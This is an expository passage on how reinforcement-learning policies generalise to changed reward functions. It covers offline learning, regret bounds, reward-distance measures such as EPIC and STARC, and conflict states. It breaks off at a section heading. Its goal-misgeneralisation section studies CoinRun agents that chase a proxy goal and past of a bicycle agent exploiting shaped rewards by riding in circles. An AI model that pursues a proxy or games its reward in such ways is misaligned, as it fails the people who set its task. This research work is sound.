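# Generalisation of reinforcement-learning policies to changed reward functions, and the shortage of offline studies

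## Rewards, policies, contexts and fixed datasets

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions from numerical rewards. After each action, the agent's surroundings change and it receives a reward. Over many repetitions, its behaviour gradually shifts towards earning a high total. The reward function is the rule that produces the rewards, and it defines the task. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. A training run normally uses only one reward function, so the resulting policy is trained for one task.

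Generalisation to a changed reward function means acting well on a task whose rewards were not used in training. The new rewards might specify a new destination, a new thing to avoid, or a different balance between speed and safety. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) named this and offline learning as two underexplored settings that needed benchmarks. In offline learning, the agent has only a fixed set of recordings and cannot experiment.

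### One robot in one building

The standard model of a reinforcement-learning problem is the Markov decision process. For a robot that carries parcels around a block of flats, its parts are these:

- a set of states $S$: where the robot stands, how full its battery is, whether it holds a parcel;
- a set of actions $A$: move, turn, call the lift, put the parcel down;
- the dynamics $T(s'|s,a)$, which give the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ (the lift sometimes fails to come);
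- the reward function $R(s,a,s')$, say 10 points for a parcel at the right door and 0 for everything else;
- a distribution over starting states, here the charging points;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If the robot sees the world through a camera that misses part of the state, the process is partially observable, and the model also includes an observation function.

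A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the discounted sum of the rewards it collects, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, with $t$ counting steps from 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the return is $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$ if the lift gets the parcel to the door on the fourth step, and $0.9^6 \times 10 = 5.31$ if the stairs get it there on the seventh.

The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the return to expect from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return to expect if the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The two fit together step by step:

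$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma V^\pi(s')\,\right]$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. An agent that knows the Q-function of the best policy can act by picking the action with the highest Q-value. At the foot of the building, that action is taking the lift, which has a Q-value of 7.29 compared with 5.31 for the alternative.

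Now suppose the residents complain and the owner deducts 4 points whenever the robot enters the lift. The lift's value falls to 3.29, below that of the stairs. The building hasn't changed, so everything the robot learned about doors, floors and lifts is still true, but its Q-function and the policy derived from it are now wrong.

### Many contexts, and the gap between training and test

Discussing generalisation requires a collection of such problems, which Kirk and colleagues describe as a contextual Markov decision process. Each episode (one run of the task) has a context $c$, which may be a random seed, an identifier or a list of parameters. The context stays fixed within an episode but can change between episodes. Formally, it is part of the state, and the reward function, dynamics, observation function and starting states all take it as an input. Only the set of available actions is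 the same in every context. For the robot, the context might consist of the building, the address on the parcel, the time of day and the grip of the floor.

The agent may or may not observe the context. The robot can read the address, but it probably has no gauge for the floor.

A generalisation problem then consists of a contextual process, a set of training contexts $C_{train}$ and a set of test contexts $C_{test}$. The agent trains in $C_{train}$, and the aim is to maximise expected return in $C_{test}$. The survey's running example is Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games with automatically generated levels. An agent plays 200 fixed levels of a game for 25 million steps, and researchers then score it on the full distribution of levels, which includes those 200. *Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the training and test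 sets share no contexts.

Write $J(\pi, C)$ for the return of policy $\pi$ averaged over the contexts in $C$. The generalisation gap is

$$\text{gap}(\pi) = J(\pi, C_{train}) - J(\pi, C_{test})$$

A policy that averages 8 in training and 5 on the test has a gap of 3. A policy that acts at random will probably do equally badly in both sets, so its gap will be near zero, as if it generalised perfectly. Kirk and colleagues also warn that the size of the gap may mean little if the training and test rewards are not comparable, and this problem is worst when the reward itself changes. If a parcel is worth 10 points in training buildings and 20 in test buildings, a robot that delivers half as often in the test still shows no gap. Kirk and colleagues advise reporting test performance first and using the gap to break ties, or to inform users who care more about avoiding surprises at deployment than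 about the highest expected score.

Four things can differ between contexts. The car examples below come from the same survey.

| What varies | Delivery robot | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Starting states | The shift begins at another charging point | The trip begins in another location |
| Dynamics | A wet floor makes the wheels slip | The road surface changes |
| Observations | The corridor lights are off at night | Weather and daylight change the view |
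| Reward | The parcel has another address | The passenger wants another destination |

Real changes often come together, as when a new building differs in layout, floors and lighting. Benchmarks tend to combine changes too, and none of the 55 environments in the survey varied the reward alone. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) separates a change in reward from a change in dynamics more cleanly, using the example of a smart thermostat. An agent that learned to hold a house at 22°C faces a new reward if it must now hold the house at 18°C, and new dynamics if it is moved to an office block with the target still at 22°C.

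### Two meanings of "zero-shot", and what falls outside both

Two research programmes with different requirements have "zero-shot" in their names, and papers do not always distinguish between them.

Zero-shot generalisation, as Kirk and colleagues define it, is the contextual problem above with no training in the test contexts and no data from them. A policy with memory may still adapt to what it observes during an episode, but it gets no practice episodes first. The delivery robot, for example, trains in many buildings and is then evaluated from its first trip in a new one.

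Zero-shot reinforcement learning keeps the agent in one environment and changes only the reward. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2023) divides the problem into two phases. The agent first observes transitions (state, action, next state) without rewards and compresses them into a representation of the environment. Later, someone specifies a reward function, and the agent must immediately produce a good policy using only elementary computations, with no further learning or planning. For example, a delivery robot might spend a month learning how a building works without making any deliveries, then follow the instruction "take this to flat 12 and stay out of the lobby" without more training.

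Touati and colleagues point out that, ignoring practicality, one could handle any reward function by listing every possible one up to some precision and training a policy for each. The research problem is how to exploit what those policies have in common.

*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the same setting as a family of decision processes with identical states, actions, dynamics, starting distribution and discount factor, and a reward function $r$ drawn from a set $\mathcal{R}$. Training may use rewards, but only arbitrary ones that carry no information about the test tasks. The paper rules out fine-tuning and planning because both create behaviour that the learned representation did not already contain.

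"Zero-shot" is less sharply defined than the name suggests. The user may supply the reward as a formula or only as a small set of states with their scores, and Touati and colleagues call the second case few-shot. The term also leaves open how much computation the agent may do once it has the reward. Di Ventura and colleagues propose a strict standard, "instant extraction", under which the computation needed to produce the policy does not grow with the number of behaviours in the representation. Some methods usually called zero-shot fail this standard because they search through their stored policies at test time.

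Zero-shot reinforcement learning could be written as a contextual process in which the context affects only the reward, but its test conditions would still differ from those of zero-shot generalisation. In zero-shot generalisation, the agent may train on rewards much like those in the test, and it is not guaranteed to find out what the new reward is. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, the agent does not train on the test tasks, but it receives the new reward before it has to act.

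Adaptation with further training falls outside both. Transfer learning and meta-reinforcement learning (training an agent so that it learns new tasks quickly) typically allow several episodes in the test context before performance is scored, and Jeen distinguishes them from zero-shot reinforcement learning on that basis. Jeen also uses "zero-shot reinforcement learning" broadly enough to cover changed dynamics, so the label doesn't reliably identify the problem studied. It is safer to check what the agent received at test time and how much practice it had.

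### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns the best policy it can from a static dataset of transitions, without any new interaction (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020, *Offline Reinforcement Learning*). Each transition consists of a state, an action, the next state and a reward. A hospital, for example, has years of treatment records but cannot let a half-trained policy try out treatments on patients. The policy that generated the data, whether a doctor's or an old controller's, is called the behaviour policy.

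The dataset limits what the agent can learn. Coverage is the extent to which the data contain the states and actions that matter. If the robot that collected the data never went near the service lift, no algorithm is guaranteed to discover that the lift halves the journey. Levine and colleagues assume adequate coverage, noting that in 2020 nobody had a useful formal condition for when a dataset suffices. Whether coverage is adequate also depends on the task. Six months of deliveries to the lower floors may cover those deliveries very well but contain almost no information about deliveries to the roof.

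The simplest way to use the records is behavioural cloning, which copies the recorded actions. It treats the dataset as a supervised-learning problem, with the state as input and the recorded action as the label, and ignores rewards. Small errors can compound, because one wrong turn takes the robot to a place that the demonstrator never visited and the training data doesn't cover, and it may stay lost for the rest of the trip. Levine and colleagues show that even with optimal actions as labels, a cloned policy with error rate $\epsilon$ on familiar states can make a number of mistakes that grows as $H^2\epsilon$ over a trip of $H$ steps. If an expert could also label the states that the learned policy itself reaches, the growth would be only $H\epsilon$. For an error rate of 1% and a trip of 100 steps, $H\epsilon$ is 1 and $H^2\epsilon$ is 100, which allows a mistake at every step.

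Cloning also copies the demonstrator's task. That is fine if the behaviour policy was already optimal for the test task, in which case, Jeen notes, offline learning reduces to imitation. Otherwise the agent has to stitch, which means joining parts of different recorded trajectories into one that isn't in the dataset. A changed reward usually makes stitching necessary, because the demonstrator was pursuing a different goal.

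Stitching requires value estimates, and these go wrong offline in a particular way. Q-learning, the classic method, trains its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where the maximum runs over every possible next action, including those absent from the data. Suppose the robot's records from the lift lobby contain only the lift and the stairs, with sound estimates of 7 and 5. Nobody ever sent the robot down the rubbish chute. The neural network still outputs a number for the chute, and if that number happens to be 9, the maximum is 9. The error then spreads backwards, because the discounted value of reaching the lobby becomes 8.1 when it should be 6.3.

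Ordinary online learning corrects this overestimate because the robot tries the chute once and the estimate drops. Offline, the robot can't try it, so the maximum keeps selecting whichever estimates are too high and the policy learns to prefer those actions. As Levine and colleagues explain, the errors accumulate over successive rounds of training. During training, only unfamiliar actions cause these errors, since the method never evaluates a state outside the dataset. Unfamiliar states become a problem later, when the robot acts on the finished policy.

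Pessimism is the usual remedy. The algorithm lowers its estimates for actions that the data do not support, so that any errors are underestimates. Weltevrede and colleagues define a pessimistic value function as a lower bound on the true Q-values for every action in every state of the dataset, and they measure the amount of pessimism by the largest shortfall. With the chute's estimate lowered to 2, the algorithm chooses the lift again. But pessimism also lowers the estimate for a service lift missing from the dataset, however good that lift really is.

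Four offline methods recur in the experiments on generalisation. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced conservative Q-learning (CQL), which adds a penalty that lowers the Q-values of actions the policy favours and raises those of actions in the data, so that the policy's estimated value falls below its true value. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduced implicit Q-learning (IQL), which estimates how good the better recorded actions in each state are, using an average that gives high values extra weight, and so never evaluates an unseen action. It then clones the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that score well. Batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) draws candidate actions from a learned imitation of the behaviour policy and permits only small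 adjustments to them. With one candidate and no adjustment, it is the same as cloning. The Decision Transformer uses no value function. It trains a sequence model, of the kind used in chatbots, to predict the next action from the history and the return still to come, so that a user can ask for a high return at deployment.

In their standard form, all of these assume that the reward is the same in the dataset and at deployment. Jeen observes that online and offline reinforcement learning share this assumption, and that the standard methods have no mechanism for handling a task that changes between training and test.

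## How far a policy carries over when it is not told that the reward has changed

Suppose the delivery robot is not told about the new 4-point penalty for entering the lift. It keeps taking the lift and earns 3.29 per trip, when the stairs would have earned 5.31. The difference of 2.02 is the policy's regret, which is the return of the best policy for the new reward minus the return of the policy in use.

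If the owner had deducted only 1 point, the lift would still be worth 6.29 and would still be the better route. The robot's score would fall, but its regret would be zero, because no other policy could do better. Regret is the number that matters when deciding whether to keep an old policy. It is easy to calculate with two routes, but not in most real problems, because nobody knows the best policy for the new reward. A guarantee that depends only on the two reward functions is therefore useful.

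### A guarantee from the largest difference

Let $e$ be the largest difference between the old and new rewards over all states and actions. Let $\pi_{old}$ and $\pi_{new}$ be optimal policies for the two rewards, and let $J_{old}$ and $J_{new}$ stand for return under each. The regret splits into two parts:

$$J_{new}(\pi_{new}) - J_{new}(\pi_{old}) = \big[J_{new}(\pi_{new}) - J_{old}(\pi_{old})\big] + \big[J_{old}(\pi_{old}) - J_{new}(\pi_{old})\big]$$

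The right-hand bracket contains one policy's scores under two rewards. The policy behaves identically under both, so the scores differ by at most $e$ at each step, and the discounted sum of these differences is at most $e + \gamma e + \gamma^2 e + \dots = e/(1-\gamma)$.

The left-hand bracket compares the best return available under each reward. Take $\pi_{new}$ and score it with the old reward. Its return falls by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$, and the result cannot exceed $J_{old}(\pi_{old})$, because $\pi_{old}$ is the best policy there. So this bracket is also at most $e/(1-\gamma)$, and together

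$$\text{regret} \le \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}$$

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) proves this bound, with the same split, for every starting state and first action. If training left the old policy slightly short of optimal, the bound grows by that shortfall.

Take rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.95$, so the highest possible return is $1/(1-0.95) = 20$. If no reward changes by more than 0.05, the old policy loses at most $2 \times 0.05 \times 20 = 2$, a tenth of the maximum. The loss can be this large. Suppose the robot can patrol either the east or the west wing, both give a reward of 0.50 per step, and it has settled on the east. If the rewards change to 0.45 for the east and 0.55 for the west, the robot gets a return of 9 when it could have got 11.

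The example depends on a tie, and ties can also make the optimal policy change abruptly. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows that when the reward changes by at most $e$, the optimal Q-values move by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$, but if two actions were equally good, an arbitrarily small change can make the optimal policy switch actions. An appendix to *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives a simple case in which the reward is $cx$, where $x$ is the agent's position. The agent should go right if $c$ is positive and left if it is negative, so a small change in $c$ can reverse the optimal policy only when $c$ is near zero.

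Such a jump may barely affect the score. If $c$ moves from 0.01 to −0.01, the old policy heads in exactly the wrong direction but loses very little, as the bound requires. Jumps matter more when people care about the behaviour itself as well as the score. Xu's main concern is language models, where users read the output directly. A reward based only on correct final answers does not distinguish between sound and invented derivations that reach the same answer. Xu also proves that adding a reward for randomness (entropy regularisation) makes the policy change smoothly with the reward, though it lowers the return somewhat.

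### Why the size of the change is a poor guide

The bound stops being informative once $e$ reaches half the range of the rewards, because $2e/(1-\gamma)$ is then as large as the highest possible return. Moving a goal to the next cell is enough to cause this. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1, once, for reaching the right door, and the address changes from flat 12 to flat 11. The reward at each of those doors changes by 1, so the bound allows a loss of 40, although the whole delivery is worth at most 1. The actual loss depends on the route. The robot loses nothing if it passes flat 11 on its way to flat 12, but it loses the whole reward if it comes from the other end of the corridor and stops at flat 12.

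Using a different norm (a standard way of reducing a list of differences to one size) doesn't solve this problem, because every norm still counts differences that have no effect on behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that any norm bounds the change in a policy's return, up to a constant.

Multiplying every reward by 100 is one such difference. It multiplies every policy's return by 100 and leaves their order alone. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a less obvious one, potential-based shaping. Give every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and change the reward to

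$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over $T$ steps the discounted additions sum to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$, because every potential in between is added once and subtracted once. As $T$ grows, the first term vanishes. The remaining term, $-\Phi(s_0)$, depends only on the starting state, so it is the same for every policy.

Suppose the lobby has potential 100 and everywhere else has potential 0. With $\gamma = 0.95$, entering the lobby adds 95 to the reward. Leaving it on the next step subtracts 100, which discounts to 95. The two cancel, so no route becomes better or worse despite the large changes in reward.

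Without the penalty for leaving, the robot would earn the most reward by walking in and out of the lobby all day. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 when they rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for progress towards a goal and it learned to ride in circles. Ng and colleagues traced known bugs of this kind to bonuses that do not come from a potential. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of reward transformation may make the optimal policy suboptimal for the original task.

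### Distances that discount harmless changes

A better measure would remove the harmless differences between reward functions before comparing them. Researchers developed such measures mainly to check reward functions learned from human data, but the same measures can compare the reward functions of an old task and a new one.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It first standardises each reward. Let $m(x)$ be the average reward for leaving state $x$ with a random action to a random next state, both drawn from distributions that the user chooses, and let $\bar{m}$ be the average of $m$ over random states. The standardised reward is

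$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\, m(s') - \gamma\,\bar{m}$$

Raising the potential of $s$ lowers $R(s,a,s')$ and the average reward for leaving $s$ by the same amount. The formula subtracts that average, so the shaping cancels. EPIC then takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of transitions, which removes differences of scale. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which ranges from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

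If $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are optimal for $R_A$ and $R_B$, the regret under $R_A$ of using $\pi_B$ is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{EPIC}(R_A,R_B)$$

The constant $K$ reflects how badly the sample under-represents the transitions that those two policies make. With a uniform sample, $K$ can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 40,000 for a grid of 100 cells and four moves. The theorem guarantees that regret approaches zero as the distance does, but the bound will often be far too large to be a useful estimate of the loss in a particular case.

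EPIC does not depend on an environment's dynamics, so its guarantee also covers environments that nobody has seen yet. For the same reason, a large EPIC distance does not imply high regret. If every action sends a robot to a random room, for example, all policies earn the same on average, so regret is zero however much the rewards differ.

Standardised Reward Comparison, or STARC, uses the dynamics and so gives guarantees in both directions. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, remove one more harmless difference, which concerns rewards that depend on chance. If the lift comes nine times in ten, paying 10 points when it comes and nothing when it doesn't is equivalent to paying 9 points for every call. One STARC distance standardises the reward with the value function of any fixed policy $\pi$, even a random one:

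$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\right]$$

It then divides the result by its size and measures the distance $d$ between the two standardised rewards. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be any two policies for which $R_2$ gives $\pi_2$ at least as high a return as $\pi_1$. Switching from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ then costs, under $R_1$, at most

$$U \cdot \left(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\right) \cdot d(R_1,R_2)$$

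for some constant $U$. There is also a smaller constant $L$ such that some pair of policies really does lose at least $L$ times the same product. A small STARC distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret, and the distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions.

The range of returns in that formula is also the basis of Skalse and colleagues' criticism of EPIC. EPIC's bound is relative to the size of the reward function, which can be huge even when the best and worst policies differ very little in return. A loss that is small relative to the reward function may therefore be as large as the entire difference between the best and worst policies.

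Skalse and colleagues generated random decision processes with 32 states and 4 actions and measured regret for 49,152 pairs of rewards. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.856 for STARC and 0.782 for DARD, a third distance that uses the dynamics but has no proven regret bound. They also tried STARC on a simulated robot arm with continuous movements, where they had to estimate the distance from samples. The estimate for a reward and its shaped copy was about 0.90, although the true distance is 0. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated reward. These estimates are in the right order, but no one could use them with a fixed threshold for "close enough".

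Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, criticise EPIC and DARD for averaging over many transitions, including some that nobody has sampled. A 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. The missing rewards distort the averages. Offline datasets have this problem because they contain rewards only for recorded transitions. STARC avoids it by using value functions, but Nyanhongo and colleagues object that computing these can take about as much work as the policy learning that a reward distance is meant to avoid. Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, adds averaging terms to the standardisation so that it tolerates gaps in the sample.

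### CoinRun: the right reward and the wrong goal

All of these methods compare two explicitly defined rewards, and their guarantees apply to policies that are optimal for the first. But a trained policy is known only to do well on its training levels, and the training reward may be just one of many that favour the same behaviour there.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a Procgen platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. Training lasted 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin against the wall at the far right, so getting the coin and going to the right-hand end required the same actions. The researchers then tested the agents with the coin in random places.

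The agents generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles competently. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal. The designers' reward never changed, since the coin gave a reward of 10 throughout. But the policy had learned to go right, so it now faced a reward it had not learned, and only the sight of the coin indicated this. The coin still had some influence on the policy, which missed it somewhat less often than it would have if the coin were invisible.

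Further tests show how hard it is to identify the goal a policy has learned. The training method uses two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates value. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, so the actor's goal was "move right" rather than "reach the wall". The critic, however, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. Across 950 images, whether the coin was present made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates.

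The same thing happened in other games. Agents that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Agents trained to reach a yellow line later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In a game that rewarded only opening chests, agents trained where keys were scarce collected every key they could find when keys were plentiful, even though half the keys were useless.

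More varied training helps, sometimes even when the added variety is small. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the problem. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level during training, and the agent then coped with coins anywhere. Agents in the maze needed more variety, and continued to favour the corner until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area during training. *CoinRun* (2023) reports correct generalisation from an agent that went on learning in the test levels without any reward information. This is not zero-shot generalisation, because the agent trained in the test contexts.

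*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few informative levels may not be enough. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and 1% of training levels are informative, meaning that they distinguish the true goal from the proxy (the stand-in goal, such as the corner), then a policy that follows the proxy everywhere loses at most 0.01 in average training return. Training can easily stop within 0.01 of the optimum, so it may produce this policy. In three maze games, ordinary training produced policies that followed the proxy until about 10% of levels were informative in two of the games and about 1% in the third.

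Their remedy is to train on the levels where the current policy's regret is highest. A policy that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so those levels come up more often. In theory, a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum loses at most $\varepsilon$ on any mix of levels. In the experiments, the best version was robust in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was informative, but it relied on knowing each level's maximum return exactly. With estimated maximums, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. The method also needs a correct reward signal in the informative levels and a way to find or generate them, and a fixed dataset that contains no such levels provides neither.

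Langosco and colleagues count a policy as misgeneralising if its behaviour looks goal-directed by a formal criterion and its test reward is low, but they never formally define "low", as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use regret against the best policy for the test level, which at least provides a reference point.

### Deciding whether a fixed policy will do

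Sometimes the reward changes back and forth, and the policy cannot tell which version applies. Because return is linear in the reward, the best such policy is the one that is optimal for the average reward. Suppose the lift charge is 4 points on half of all days and nothing on the rest. With the average charge of 2, the lift is worth 5.29 and the stairs are worth 5.31, so the robot should always take the stairs. A robot that knew each day's charge would average 6.30, and more training on the same inputs cannot close this gap of 0.99.

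Before keeping an old policy, it is therefore worth checking the following:

1. Is the new reward only a rescaled or potential-shaped version of the old one? If so, an optimal policy stays optimal.
2. Is $2e/(1-\gamma)$ small compared with the gap between good and bad returns under the new reward? If so, the policy is safe to keep. If not, the bound settles nothing.
3. How does the old policy actually score? Recordings of it, rescored with the new reward, give its return without any retraining. The comparison should be with the best return that a planner, a person or a specially trained policy can reach.
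4. Did training include situations in which the intended goal and its obvious proxies, such as a place, a colour or a direction, called for different actions? If not, those situations should be the first tests.
5. Will different rewards call for different actions in situations that look the same to the policy? Then no fixed policy can serve them all, and the policy needs a description of the reward as an input.

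## Why changed rewards are a different problem from changed dynamics or observations

If a policy cannot tell two conflicting rewards apart, it would be odd to count its losses as a failure to generalise. *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Irpan and Song, 2019) therefore proposes an informal rule that a test of generalisation is fair only if a single policy is optimal in every training and test context.

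Supervised learning usually meets this condition by default. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after someone changes the brightness, and it isn't labelled "dog" in one dataset and "cat" in another. In reinforcement learning, the right action for the same input can differ between contexts.

### New colours, new physics and new goals

Changes of colour usually satisfy the principle. CoinRun varies the textures of its levels, but they do not affect where the agent should jump, so one policy can be optimal under all of them. The CoinRun test with the displaced coin also satisfies the principle, because heading for the coin is optimal wherever it lies. The test was therefore fair, and the agents that ran past the coin failed it. The principle guarantees only that a suitable policy exists, and as Irpan and Song point out, a policy that is optimal in the training contexts may still perform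 poorly in others.

A change in observations can break the principle if it hides or scrambles information the policy needs. If someone secretly mirrors the delivery robot's camera image, a door on the left looks like a door on the right.

When the dynamics change, often no single policy that uses only the current observation is optimal in every context. Irpan and Song give the example of a simulated robot that observes only the positions and velocities of its joints. Gravity affects acceleration, which a single reading doesn't show, so the robot may need to apply different forces under low and high gravity even when the reading is the same. A motor with its direction reversed is an extreme case, because any policy that uses only the current state must do badly in at least one of the two contexts. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) contrasts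 this with small changes in mass or friction, for which the optimal policies remain similar.

*Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) states that two contexts share an optimal policy unless there is a conflict state, a state that the agent can reach in both and in which the optimal actions differ. In its smallest example, an action leads to a state worth 10. In a second context, the same action leads to a different state, worth 1. In a third, it leads to the original state, but the reward there has dropped to 1. The agent should choose a different action in both altered contexts, whether the dynamics or the reward changed.

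They also measured how much hidden dynamics reduce performance in CartPole, a standard task in which an agent balances a pole on a cart. One agent trained on 64 pole lengths without receiving the length as an input. It completed around 40% fewer episodes than agents that each specialised in one length.

Other kinds of change can break the principle too, but people normally change a reward because they want different behaviour, so conflict states are to be expected. Exceptions include rescaling, potential-based shaping, and goals that happen to lie in the same direction. Kirk and colleagues say the principle is much easier to check, at least intuitively, for changes in observations or starting states than for changed rewards, where they consider it often difficult or impossible to verify.

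*Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) uses a less demanding criterion, which requires one policy to come within $\epsilon$ of the best return in every context. A single policy can meet this criterion when rewards change slightly, but in the next example $\epsilon$ would have to be very large.

### A corridor with two possible goals

A corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The agent starts in cell 3 and moves one cell per step, and the episode stops when it enters either end cell. The agent receives a reward of 1 for entering cell 5 in context $R$ or cell 1 in context $L$. All other rewards are 0, the two contexts are equally likely, and $\gamma = 0.9$.

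A policy that receives the reward as an input goes straight to the correct end in both contexts. It arrives on its second step, so its return is $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$.

Now take any policy $\pi$ that doesn't receive this information. It may act at random, and it may remember everything that has happened in the episode. Let $T$ be the number of steps until the episode ends. Its returns in the two contexts are

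$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{T-1}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{ends in cell 5}\}\right], \qquad J_L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{T-1}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{ends in cell 1}\}\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Until the last step the agent sees the same cells and the same zero rewards in both contexts, so it takes each possible route with the same probability in both. The two expectations can therefore be added. An episode ends in at most one of the two cells, and never before the second step, so

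$$J_R(\pi) + J_L(\pi) \le \gamma = 0.9$$

and the average is at most 0.45. Always walking right reaches this bound, with 0.9 in one context and 0 in the other. Tossing a coin in cell 3 and then keeping to the chosen direction also reaches it, with 0.45 in each. Since average regret is at least 0.45, no uninformed policy can satisfy the relaxed principle with a smaller $\epsilon$ than that. A larger network or more training data would make no difference.

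The loss comes from the conflict in cell 3. If one context instead rewarded the first visit to cell 4 and the other rewarded the first visit to cell 5, walking right would be optimal in both. In *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies*, Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues (2023) prove a version of this contrast for an agent that has to reach a target area. For some sets of targets, a policy that doesn't receive the target does arbitrarily badly on average. If the targets overlap, the policy can head for the overlap and lose very little.

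### What an agent can learn by moving around

Suppose the reward in the corridor is always at the right-hand end, but the motor is reversed in half of all episodes. An agent with memory can press "right" once and see where it lands. If it is in cell 4, it keeps pressing "right" and earns 0.9. If it is in cell 2, it switches to "left", reaches cell 5 on the fourth step and earns $0.9^3 = 0.729$. Its average is 0.81, against 0.9 for an agent that receives the motor's direction as an input. Hidden dynamics therefore reduce the average by about 0.09, compared with 0.45 for the hidden reward.

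New dynamics show up in the transitions, which the agent observes anyway. A new reward leaves both the transitions and the observations as they were. Let $H$ be a record of states and actions without rewards, and let $c$ and $c'$ be two contexts that differ only in reward. If whoever chose the actions didn't know the reward either, $H$ is equally probable in both contexts. Bayes' rule then gives

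$$\frac{P(c \mid H)}{P(c' \mid H)} = \frac{P(H \mid c)\,P(c)}{P(H \mid c')\,P(c')} = \frac{P(c)}{P(c')}$$

A delivery robot that wanders around a building for a month, without receiving rewards or knowing the goal, learns nothing about where today's parcel should go. Each possible destination is as likely given the record of its wandering as it was before, however long the record is. The robot needs other information, such as an address label, some rewards, or a recording of someone who knew the goal.

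Experiments confirm that unrewarded experience can be enough to identify a change in dynamics. In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) recorded one trajectory of random exploration in each test environment, without rewards, and trained a network to compress such recordings into a short vector. For a simulated ant walking in wind, the vectors lay almost exactly on a circle, and their angle matched the wind direction, even for the four directions absent from training. The method needed recordings about as long as one episode, and longer ones did not help further.

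Bobrin and colleagues gave this vector to a forward-backward representation, a type of zero-shot method designed to produce a policy for any reward in one environment. They tested it in a grid of four rooms whose walls and doors moved between episodes. Without the vector, the method scored 0.25 on training layouts and 0.15 on new ones, no better than random actions. It had averaged the possible futures over all the layouts, and the resulting policy suited none of them. A method built to handle new rewards can therefore fail when the layout changes. With the vector and a further change that kept policies for different layouts separate, it scored 0.61 on new layouts.

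### Value is linear in the reward

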